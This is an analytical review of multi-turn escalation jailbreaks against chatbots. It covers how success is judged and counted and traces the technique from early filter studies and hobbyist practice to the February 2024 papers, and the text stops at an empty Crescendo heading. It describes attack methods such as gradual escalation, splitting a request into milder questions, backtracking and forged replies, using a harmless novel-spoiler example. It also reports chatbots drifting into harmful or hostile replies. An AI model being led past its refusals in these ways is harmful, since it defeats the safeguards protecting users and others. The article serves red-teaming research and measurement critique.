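# Multi-turn escalation jailbreaks and how often they have been rediscovered

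## What a multi-turn escalation jailbreak is and what would count as a new one

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a chatbot to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. In a multi-turn escalation jailbreak, the user does this over several messages, starting with harmless questions and moving step by step towards a request that the chatbot would refuse if it came first. In *SoK*, a review of the literature up to August 2026, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct methods that work through several messages or several linked conversations. Working out whether these methods exploit 45 different weaknesses or only a few takes some definitions, a little arithmetic and a rule for counting.

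### Chat models, refusals and turns

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and answer messages. This includes refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining harmful requests. Many companies also filter the messages going in and the replies coming out, so refusal is only one layer of protection (Help Net Security, *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get round restrictions on the model's output.

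As a harmless example of escalation, suppose a publisher puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss a new detective novel freely but never give away the ending, in which the victim's sister turns out to have forged the will. If a reader asks how the book ends, the chatbot refuses to say. Another reader asks who the main characters are, then what each of them wants, then what the book's themes are. The chatbot replies that the novel is about betrayal inside a family. The reader's fourth message asks whose story best shows that theme in the closing chapters, and why. A full answer would reveal that the sister forged the will.

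The example differs from a real jailbreak because the ban comes from the publisher's instructions, not refusal training. NIST treats extracting information that a user was not meant to see as a separate goal from misuse. The conversation proceeds the same way in both cases.

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn t as

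r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

where M is the target model (the model under attack), q_t is the new message and H_{t-1} is the history, meaning every earlier message and reply. After each turn the new message and its reply join the history. With an empty history, the patient reader's fourth message is nearly meaningless, because "that theme" refers to nothing. After three turns about characters and motives, the same words ask for the ending. A filter that looked only at the fourth message would find nothing to object to. The chatbot's own replies matter here as much as the reader's questions, since it was the chatbot that brought up family betrayal.

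A single-turn attack puts everything into one message with no earlier conversation. For an attack to count as multi-turn, Li and colleagues require either at least two messages from the attacker, each with a real reply from the target, or several coordinated conversations. They exclude single messages that contain an invented dialogue. Asking "How does it end?" ten times would satisfy a message count, but it isn't escalation because the request never changes.

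### Who decides that an attack worked

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. People can do it by hand. In the automated version that NIST describes, an attacker model writes the messages, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, another language model or a search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help".

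Judges can disagree about whether a chatbot has given away the novel's ending. One might count any reply that isn't a refusal, including "it ends with a surprise", while a stricter judge would require the culprit's name. They can also disagree about whether an ending the chatbot made up counts. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker trained partly on multi-turn conversations, gives an attack no credit if the user supplies the forbidden content and only asks for a translation. Under that rule, typing in the novel's ending and asking for it in French wouldn't count, because the user learns nothing new about the plot.

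The choice of judge can greatly change the results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two models. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's were 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 and another rated it as less vulnerable, but only the second difference was statistically significant.

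The gap can be far wider. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On one target, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

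The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test behaviours for which the judge records a success. For n behaviours it is

ASR = (number of behaviours with at least one successful reply) / n

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An ASR counts the goals an attacker reached rather than the attacks that worked, so an attacker who needs fifty tries to succeed on a request can score the same as one who needs only one.

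### Why the number of tries matters

Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message can bring a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. Suppose each independent try succeeds with probability p. All k tries fail with probability (1-p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1-(1-p)^k

If p is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1-0.9^10, or about 65%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries, even though the attack does not improve from one try to the next.

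Plain repetition can therefore look like a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat exactly as written, 50 times each, with the randomness of replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about as many tries, and the best reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different judges and some requests in that test set were hardly harmful, but it is enough to make repetition the baseline a new attack should beat.

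The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another, so it can fail when some requests succeed more easily than others. If one of ten requests always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10% per try, but the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 10% after a hundred tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability. It also considers a much stricter rule that counts a request only if every try succeeds. At 90% per try, at least one success in ten tries is practically certain, but ten successes in ten tries have a probability of about 35%. Judges' mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies, independently each time, 50 failed replies produce at least one false success about 40% of the time.

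Escalation deliberately breaks the assumption of independence, since the earlier turns are meant to raise the chance of success at the last one. But multi-turn attacks also tend to get more tries. An attacker can resample (send the same or a slightly changed request again), restart the conversation, or backtrack (delete a refused message from the conversation and replace it with another). The budget is the total allowance of turns, retries, restarts and strategies. If the patient reader needs ten conversations of four messages each to get the ending, the fair comparison is with a reader who asks for it outright 40 times.

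### Two general causes of jailbreaks

The most widely used account of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

Competing objectives arise when a model's safety training conflicts with the rest of its training, which rewards following instructions and continuing text plausibly. One of their attacks asks the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless, but a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model tends to comply. The attack worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%, which suggests that much of the attack's success came from the wording of the opening.

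Mismatched generalization arises when a model has an ability that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues rewrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and answered 34% of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer only because it mostly could not understand them.

Both causes could apply to the novel. The instruction to discuss the book freely competes with the instruction to protect the ending. The chatbot's training may also have included many blunt requests for secrets but few that developed over four turns. The common claim that refusal training concentrates on single requests describes a special case of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues did not test that claim, and they listed the effectiveness of multi-round attacks among their open questions.

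NIST uses the two causes to categorize manual jailbreaks, but it is less settled whether they explain why jailbreaks work. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of the commercial models they attacked, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. The categories are also very broad. Two attacks can both rely on mismatched generalization and have little else in common, so knowing an attack's cause does not establish whether it is new.

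### Four kinds of contribution

NIST credits Crescendo, a 2024 attack, with introducing the idea of a multi-turn attack that begins with harmless-looking messages. Many methods have followed, and people disagree about the value of adding more. The blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) complains that most jailbreak papers look the same and that the field has become a contest for scores, and it calls for work that can uncover new vulnerabilities. Judging that complaint requires separating the different things a paper can contribute.

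A paper may report a new weakness, which is a way for the target to fail that earlier work had not described. It may offer a new search procedure, which is a better way to find conversations that exploit a known weakness. Zhang and colleagues break an attack into an overall plan, a way of writing messages, a way of revising those that fail, and a rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. A program that finds the patient reader's four questions in a minute, when a person needed an afternoon, is a real advance in search even though the chatbot's weakness has not changed. A paper may also bring new evidence, such as tests on more models, a better judge or a fair budget, or it may give a known attack a new name. Most papers do more than one of these things.

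Deciding when a weakness is new is hard, and software security has faced the same problem. The CVE Program (2016), which maintains a public catalogue of software flaws, proposed in draft counting rules that flaws get separate numbers if they can be fixed independently, instead of being sorted by type. A later version of the rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, assigns a single number when several products share the same vulnerable code.

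The test used here adapts that idea. A weakness counts as new if it remains after developers fix the old one, needs a different defence, or works by a different process inside the model. This test is specific to this report and is not an established standard.

Wei and colleagues' results illustrate how a model trained to resist one kind of jailbreak can remain vulnerable to another. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of four popular role-play jailbreaks, three failed on every request to Claude and the fourth worked on 9%, whereas three of the four worked on at least half the requests to GPT-4. But Base64, which exploits a different weakness, still worked on 38% of requests to Claude.

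This kind of evidence depends on how thorough the repair is. If the publisher only blocks the word "ending", a reader can get past the fix by asking about the last chapter, without having found anything new. Combinations are harder to judge. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together. A combination that succeeded after thorough repairs against each technique would pass the test, even though all the techniques in it were already known.

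Whether an attack needs a different defence is often easier to see. Li and colleagues sort attacks by how much a defender has to observe: one turn, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations. A monitor that covered the whole discussion of the novel could detect where the questions were heading. It would miss a reader who asked who inherits the house in one chat, who handled the will in a second and who leaves town in a third, and then combined the answers.

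Differences inside the model are the hardest to establish, because how similar two conversations look doesn't show whether they defeat a refusal in the same way. One attack might weaken the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, while another might get an answer with that signal intact. Telling them apart requires measuring the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot do on a commercial chatbot that returns only text. If nobody has made those measurements or tried the relevant repair, a claim to have found a new weakness is unproven, however high the attack's success rate.

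## What testers and chatbot users knew before 2024

NIST credits Crescendo with the idea of a multi-turn attack, but researchers had been studying how a conversation can defeat a safety system since at least 2019. They worried mostly about chatbots insulting people rather than giving away dangerous information, and many of the systems they tested had no refusal training. Their results are therefore better evidence of how a conversation affects a filter or a language model than of how to get past a refusal.

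### Insults that need a context

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a filter that would recognise offensive messages even when people tried to fool it. They trained a classifier to label messages as safe or offensive, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they found offensive but that the classifier passed as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the process. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

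For the fourth round, the researchers changed the task so that workers saw part of a friendly chat between two people and had to continue it with something offensive. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the strongest classifier so far. In one chat, a person says they cook now and then but prefer reading, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count, which isn't rude on its own. The length of the workers' messages also fell, from 46 characters in the third round to about 37, because part of the insult came from the chat.

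The patient reader's fourth question about the detective novel gets past a filter in the same way. To measure how much the preceding chat helps a classifier, Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on the fourth round's 3,000 offensive replies, mixed with safe ones. They scored each classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. The best design scored 59.0 without the preceding chat and 66.4 with it. A much simpler model scored 37.1 without the chat and only 23.6 with it, because it averages the words it reads and can't relate the new message to the earlier ones.

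Nobody escalated anything in this experiment. Each worker added a message to a conversation between other people, and there was no chatbot to reply.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to goad a chatbot into an unsafe reply over conversations of 14 messages, or seven turns. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations, and the chatbot produced at least one offensive message in 79% of them.

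Unsafe replies became more likely as a conversation went on. Xu and colleagues measured this with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors at once change the odds of an outcome. It allowed for which chatbot the worker had, how experienced the worker was and which instructions the worker had read. Each further message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by e^0.14, or about 1.15. The chatbot's seventh reply comes twelve messages after its first, so by then the odds were higher by a factor of

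e^(12 × 0.14) ≈ 5.4

The researchers believed that workers were discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. But the workers' own messages also grew more offensive over a conversation, and the chatbots answered about a third of offensive messages offensively, compared with 12.9% of safe ones. Ruder messages would therefore have produced some of the trend even if the workers had learned nothing. Neither explanation involves the conversation itself weakening the chatbot's resistance, which would matter most for escalation.

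By 2020, crowdworkers were already being advised to sound harmless, an approach closer to the later attacks. Workers often started with swearing, which existing filters caught easily, so the researchers changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The chatbots then gave more unsafe replies, even though the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages.

Xu and colleagues also used the conversations to train filters. On their test set, filters that had not been trained on these conversations reached an F1 of about 61. A filter trained on them but given only the latest message reached 78.3, and one also given the earlier messages reached 80.8, so most of the gain came from training on deliberate attacks rather than from context. In a separate comparison, a filter trained on single messages scored 76.6 on single messages but only 66.7 on six at once, while a filter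 trained on six at once scored 80.4. This drop is a small case of mismatched generalization, in a filter rather than in a chatbot's refusals.

### Attacker models and paid red teams

Crowdworkers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced them with an attacker model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model, and steered only by a written prompt. Gopher also wrote the attacks, and a smaller classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations judged the chatbot's replies.

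"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" mostly tested single questions. Without special training, the attacker model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The rate rose above 40% after reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker for drawing such replies, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept repeating one trick.

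For another set of experiments, the researchers let the two models talk for up to eight turns. The attacker chose its i-th message x_i from the distribution

p_r(x_i | y_{i-1}, x_{i-1}, ..., y_1, x_1)

where the x's are its own messages and the y's are the target's replies. In other words, the attacker could read the whole history before writing, just as the target could. The researchers generated 4,000 conversations with each of four methods. One method produced ordinary conversation for comparison. The other three told the attacker to provoke the target subtly, in some cases after a ready-made opening question or with sample conversations from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection.

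With all three hostile methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive the longer the unbroken run of offensive replies before it. Perez and colleagues concluded that developers should end such conversations as early as possible.

It is harder to say whether the earlier replies caused the later ones. A language model continues text plausibly, so a chatbot that has been rude for three turns may well stay rude. But some subjects invite offensive replies at any point in a conversation, and looking only at conversations with seven offensive replies in a row selects for those subjects. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the attacker's messages and replacing the target's offensive replies with harmless ones, but not by comparing conversations as they happened.

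The dialogue attacker was also simple by later standards. It had no specific forbidden answer as its target, and it didn't backtrack or restart when a line of questioning failed. By October 2023, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* had described attacker models trained to work over several rounds. These models tended to drop subjects where they rarely succeeded and move to easier ones, whereas an escalating attacker keeps the same goal and changes its approach.

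Anthropic also used human attackers, on a larger scale than Xu and colleagues. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They asked for four turns per conversation, and most conversations had between one and four. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so a four-turn conversation gave the worker eight chances to get a harmful reply.

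The workers attacked models of three sizes and four types. The first type was a plain language model set up for conversation, and the second had a longer prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and showed only the two that an automated scorer rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. This type is the closest to a modern chatbot with refusal training.

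On average, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but other people often disagreed with them. When three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to an automated harmlessness score, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

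Despite its size, the study did not settle whether escalation works. Ganguli and colleagues scored each reply in light of everything before it, but then summarised each conversation by its worst score, which shows whether the conversation went wrong but not when. In two of the conversations they printed, the chatbot went along with a harmful question at first, then began to refuse as the requests became worse, contrary to the later idea that escalation makes models comply. Two chosen examples cannot show how common this was, but escalating requests can evidently make a model more likely to refuse as well as less likely.

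Anthropic trained its harmlessness scorer on comparisons from these conversations, so at least one developer was using multi-turn attacks in safety training by 2022, though this doesn't show how far such data shaped refusal training in general. Anthropic's staff had also found that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but no such attack appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations. Some knowledge of how to break chatbots was already spreading outside the datasets.

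### Bing Chat and unintended drift

In February 2023 a much larger public learned that long conversations with a chatbot could go wrong. Microsoft had just opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users, who were soon posting strange exchanges. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* recounts that, after enough questions from one user, the chatbot called that user an "enemy" and asked them to stop talking to it. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, describes a New York Times reporter's conversation about psychology and the chatbot's inner desires, in which the chatbot eventually produced declarations of love and called the reporter's marriage loveless.

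On February 17 Microsoft capped Bing conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quoted the company as saying that long sessions tend to "confuse the underlying chat model". Microsoft argued that most users found what they wanted within five turns, according to Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session*. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reported that the company also admitted it "didn't fully envision" some of the ways people were using the chatbot. Five days after the cap, Search Engine Land reported that Microsoft was raising it to six turns per session and 60 per day.

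Much of this was drift, in which a chatbot's replies change as the conversation grows. Unlike an escalating attacker, the user need not be seeking a forbidden answer. Some Bing users were probing on purpose, and Microsoft acknowledged that people could "provoke" the chatbot into unhelpful replies. But a declaration of love that nobody had requested is poor evidence that a user can steer a chatbot to a chosen answer. The word "confuse" also leaves the mechanism unclear. The model might have been copying the tone of its earlier replies, or its original instructions might have lost influence as the conversation grew, and these problems would need different fixes.

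A cap on turns limits the conversation history whatever is causing the drift, so it is a sensible emergency measure. It is less effective against a deliberate attacker. The patient reader needs only four questions to get the novel's ending, and most of the Anthropic crowdworkers' conversations would have fitted within five turns. With a limit of 50 turns a day, a user could also run ten five-turn sessions, starting afresh after each failure.

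### Escalation among hobbyists

The clearest early account of deliberate escalation is *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which reports interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, for fun or for a living. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release and more than a year before Crescendo.

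The researchers identified 35 techniques from these interviews, including "Escalating", in which the user gets the model to agree to something small and then asks for slightly more at every turn. Their example comes from a participant who liked to make chatbots explain how to turn the world into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about an AI system that pursues a silly goal without limit. The participant would first ask how to get as many paper clips as possible, and the chatbot would suggest building a factory. The participant would then ask for a thousand tons, then a million. The chatbot usually did not suggest converting all the matter on Earth until the participant pressed for it.

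This already has the full structure of the later attack. The same participant described a second version that relies more on the chatbot's own words. The user asks for an ordinary forum post, then repeatedly asks the chatbot to make it more unpleasant, so each step only requires the chatbot to revise text it has already written. The participant said the chatbot was almost always willing.

Other participants described ways of handling failed attempts that later papers automated. Some resampled by regenerating the reply, and some started a new session. One, who was writing stories with a model, complained that once it had introduced werewolves there was no way back, and that "you just have to undo until there are no more werewolves". This is backtracking, although it was used to rescue a story rather than to get around a refusal.

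The interviews are good evidence of what people did, but not of how well it worked. Inie and colleagues chose not to count how many participants used each technique because they wanted to map the range of methods. They illustrate escalation with one person's recollections, which include no success rate and no comparison with asking directly. The interviews place the practice in January 2023 at the latest, but that date needs some care because the passages described here come from the December 2024 revision of a paper first posted in November 2023.

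Older records of informal escalation may well exist. Hobbyists shared what they found on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, often as screenshots and sometimes in private groups. One interviewee estimated that the core of the scene was at most a dozen people on Twitter. Knowledge shared this way is hard to date, so the interviews give only a latest possible date for when informal escalation began and don't establish who did it first.

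### Multi-step attacks that do not escalate

*Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is less about escalation than its title suggests. The researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses and phone numbers, comparing a direct request with two attacks. In the first, they sent ChatGPT a known jailbreak text, kept its real reply and then made the request. In the second, which they called the multi-step prompt, they wrote the reply themselves, so that ChatGPT appeared to have accepted the jailbreak. They also invited it to guess if it did not know the answer.

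The "steps" are therefore parts of a prepared script. The script opens with an undisguised jailbreak, so the request does not grow from harmless to harmful. The attacker also does not adapt to the target, because the only reply before the request is forged. In the notation used earlier, an escalating attacker builds the history H_{t-1} one real reply at a time, whereas these researchers wrote it themselves. The name comes from the finding that language models reason better when told to think step by step.

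The forgery worked in one setting, where the targets were 88 people whose addresses appear often in the Enron emails, a large public archive from a collapsed energy company. On a single try, the direct request recovered no correct addresses, the jailbreak with a real reply recovered 26, and the one with a forged reply recovered 37. Taking the most common answer from five tries raised the total to 52. The researchers introduced the forged reply and the invitation to guess together, so the extra successes cannot be credited to either alone.

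For less well-known people, the scripted jailbreak recovered no more correct addresses than the ordinary one. When asked for the addresses of 50 university staff, ChatGPT gave 10 answers after the ordinary jailbreak and 48 after the scripted one, but only two were correct in each case. For 100 people who appear rarely in the Enron archive, the scripted jailbreak produced 97 answers, all of them wrong. A judge that only checked for refusals would have rated the attack nearly perfect, although it mostly produced guesses.

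### On record and only folklore by the end of 2023

By the end of 2023, the strongest published evidence was about filters. Dinan and colleagues had shown that people could get past a filter more easily when part of a message's meaning came from the conversation around it, and Xu and colleagues had built a filter that checked several messages together. Published work had also shown that failures became more common later in hostile conversations, and that an attacker model could hold such a conversation without human help. None of these findings required a target that would have refused the same request if asked directly.

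The evidence for escalation itself was much thinner. Practitioners knew the technique and could describe it, but nobody in these studies had measured it. The same was true of building on the chatbot's own text and of undoing a turn that had gone badly. The studies also did not show whether escalation works better than asking directly the same number of times.

Later papers still had plenty to contribute in search and evidence, but it is harder to argue that they discovered the weakness, since a hobbyist was already using it on paper clips by January 2023.

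## The first papers and Crescendo, February to April 2024

In February 2024 three research groups posted papers on attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, and Crescendo followed in April. Hobbyists had been using much the same attacks for at least a year. The new papers measured how often the attacks worked on chatbots that refused the same requests when asked directly.

### Questions prepared in advance

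The first of the four came from Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*. They observed that most jailbreaks rework the harmful request itself and send it with no prior conversation. Their Contextual Interaction Attack, which they presented as a new form of attack, precedes the request with harmless questions and the target model's answers.

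An attacker model, guided by a few handwritten examples, turns a harmful request into a short list of questions that move gradually towards it. The attacker sends these one at a time and then makes the request. The standard version has two preparatory questions, so the target reads the history

H_2 = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2)

before it answers the third message. The attacker model writes all the questions before the conversation starts, and the same list serves for every target. It is as if a reader of the detective novel wrote three questions on a card at home and read them out whatever the chatbot replied. The replies still affect the outcome, because the target sees them, but the attacker doesn't use them to choose what to ask next.

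Cheng and colleagues tried 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and had people judge the replies. The attack worked on 86% of the requests to both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and on 52% of those to Llama-2-7b, a smaller open model from Meta. Filters that look for strange text had no effect, because the questions are in ordinary English. Wrapping each message in a reminder to behave responsibly halved the success rate on Llama-2-7b to 26%.

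To find out what made the attack work, the researchers ran smaller tests on Llama-2-13b with 15 requests, each tried twice. A reworded request with no preparatory questions succeeded in 20% of tries. One question raised this to 73.3%, two to 87.6% and three to 90%, but with four it fell to 83.3%. (Thirty tries cannot produce 87.6%, so the true figure is probably 26 successes, or 86.7%.) The rates for two, three and four questions differ by only one or two conversations, but the jump from none to one is much too large to dismiss as chance.

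The questions also had to be related to the request. When the researchers put two random questions before the request, the attack succeeded 6.7% of the time, or 13.3% if they also reworded the request. When they sent both preparatory questions and the request in one message, it succeeded 40% of the time.

Another test varied which model had written the answers. The researchers copied the preparatory questions and answers from one conversation and pasted them, with the request, into a single message to Llama-2-13b. The attack worked as well as in a real conversation when the answers were Llama's own, and the success rate rose to 93.3% when they came from Mixtral, a model with weaker safety training. The researchers attributed the increase to Mixtral answering the preparatory questions, whereas Llama sometimes refused one, which spoiled the attack.

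So the target did not need to have written any of the earlier text. This makes the attack similar to the forged reply that Li, Guo and colleagues had used against ChatGPT in 2023, and complicates the psychological explanation that another group proposed later the same month.

### The foot-in-the-door effect

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment in which participants first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving. These people were then much more willing to put up a far larger and more obtrusive sign, as the jailbreak paper *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) recounts. This is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a large one.

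In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chatbots. They drew on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own actions. Someone who has agreed to a small request sees themselves as cooperative, and refusing the next one would conflict with that self-image. They argued that a chatbot faces a similar conflict between helping the user and following its safety rules, and that a series of small agreements can lead it to put helping first.

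They turned this into a program that begins with the forbidden request. If the target refuses, the program splits the request into smaller ones and tries those first, splitting again any that the target refuses. For the detective novel, if the target refuses to reveal the ending, the program might ask it to describe the family and, in another request, the quarrel over the will. Only messages that the target accepts go into the conversation history, so it no longer sees the requests it refused. This is backtracking, and it was in print two months before Crescendo.

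On 60 harmful requests to eight models, the attack succeeded 83.9% of the time on average. Asking directly worked on no more than 15% of the requests to any model. The attack succeeded on 65% of the requests to GPT-4 and 68.3% of those to Claude 2, while two existing automated attacks had no success against Claude 2 in 20 rounds. GPT-4 judged the replies, and its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 91% of the time on a sample of 96 conversations.

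It is less clear how much of this success came from escalation. The version that Wang and colleagues tested also set its requests inside a piece of fiction, which they listed among the known jailbreak techniques. Success rose as they let the program split requests more times, and they concluded that smaller steps lowered the model's vigilance. But each extra round of splitting also gave the program more messages to send, so without a fixed message budget, the higher success could have come from either smaller steps or additional tries.

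Wang and colleagues used the comparison with psychology to give attackers sensible advice, which was to open with something that is hard to refuse, stay on the subject, ask for a little more each time and soften any request that fails. A hobbyist had already described most of this procedure under the name "Escalating" in the interviews by Inie and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues did not cite. They claimed to be first mainly in using cognitive psychology to explain jailbreaks.

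The comparison is much weaker as an explanation of what happens inside a model. A person who puts up a sign may come to care more about safe driving and take that attitude into the next request. An ordinary chatbot's weights do not change during a conversation, so anything that carries over from one turn to the next has to be in the text. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the text can be enough even when the target has agreed to nothing, because the attack also worked when Mixtral wrote the earlier answers. A couple of unrelated questions also did not make Llama generally more cooperative. These were small tests on one target, and Wang and colleagues said that the early requests should be relevant to the final one. Even so, anyone who takes the analogy literally has to explain why another model's answers worked at least as well as the target's own.

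Wang and colleagues did not measure anything inside the models. They conceded that psychology cannot explain why meaningless strings of characters also work as jailbreaks, but they took the success of psychological explanations elsewhere as support for the idea that language models have a human-like mind. A model that simply continues text plausibly would also tend to follow a conversation where it was heading, so we cannot tell from a high success rate which account is right.

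### "Speak Out of Turn" and its three judges

*Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the last of the February papers, concluded that "current safety alignments of language models ignore multi-turn dialogue" (alignment is the training meant to keep a model's behaviour in line with human values). That diagnosis, which people often associate with Crescendo, was published before the Crescendo paper.

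Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote more carefully that developers typically use single exchanges when they train a model on examples of safe answers. They added that red-teaming and training from human feedback do use longer conversations, but ones that stay on a single topic. This description fits the conversations Anthropic collected in 2022 better than the word "ignore" does. Zhou and colleagues did not inspect the training data of the commercial models they attacked, so they inferred the diagnosis for those models from how the models failed.

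Their attack splits a harmful question into several milder ones that may seem only loosely related. In the last turn, the attacker asks the target to combine its answers or reverse them. A reader of the detective novel could ask why each of the other relatives could not have forged the will, and then ask who that leaves. The questions don't have to get bolder, so the method is only partly escalation. It depends at least as much on splitting up the answer and putting it together at the end.

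The researchers split all 520 AdvBench requests by hand, into an average of 2.43 questions each, and also had GPT-4 split them automatically. They sent both sets to five commercial models. When they sent the original requests directly, GPT-4 rated at most 0.6% of any model's replies as harmful. GPT-4, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, and OpenAI's moderation service then judged the multi-turn conversations. The table gives the share of the automatically split conversations that each judge rated as harmful.

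| Target model | GPT-4 as judge | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.6% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | 38.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 83.1% | 18.3% | 12.2% |
| Claude 1 | 74.4% | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude 2 | 62.3% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

The attack's measured success rate on GPT-4 ranged from zero to more than a third, depending on the judge. Which models appeared safer also depended on the judge. As a judge, GPT-4 detected more harm in Claude 2's conversations than in GPT-3.5's, while the other two judges detected more in GPT-3.5's.

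Part of the reason is that GPT-4 had to judge whether a text was potentially harmful overall, not whether the target had answered the original request. A conversation full of warnings about a dangerous subject might count as harmful even if it contained nothing an attacker could use. Zhou and colleagues read some of the conversations and concluded instead that GPT-4 was better at noticing harm spread over several turns. Either explanation could be true. Human ratings would have helped to decide, but Zhou and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 partly to spare people from reading the material.

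The paper is good evidence that these models would discuss, in pieces, subjects that they refused to discuss when asked outright, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would get a usable answer. Merging the turns into a single message lowered the harmful share considerably, which suggests that splitting the question was not the only cause. Conversations with more turns also tended to be more harmful, but the researchers had decided how many questions each request needed, so differences between the requests may explain some of the trend.

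Some of the target models may also have been changing. Gemini Pro answered certain questions through its API on February 14, but the public website refused some of them a week later. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Google had noticed the problem, although the two services may have had different filters.

Zhou and colleagues cited the 2023 forged-reply attack and the red-teaming work by Perez and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues. They did not cite the other two February papers, and Wang and colleagues, who wrote one of those two, did not cite the others either. Because the papers appeared so close together, it seems more likely that several groups had the same idea at once than that anyone overlooked published work.

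### How Crescendo works

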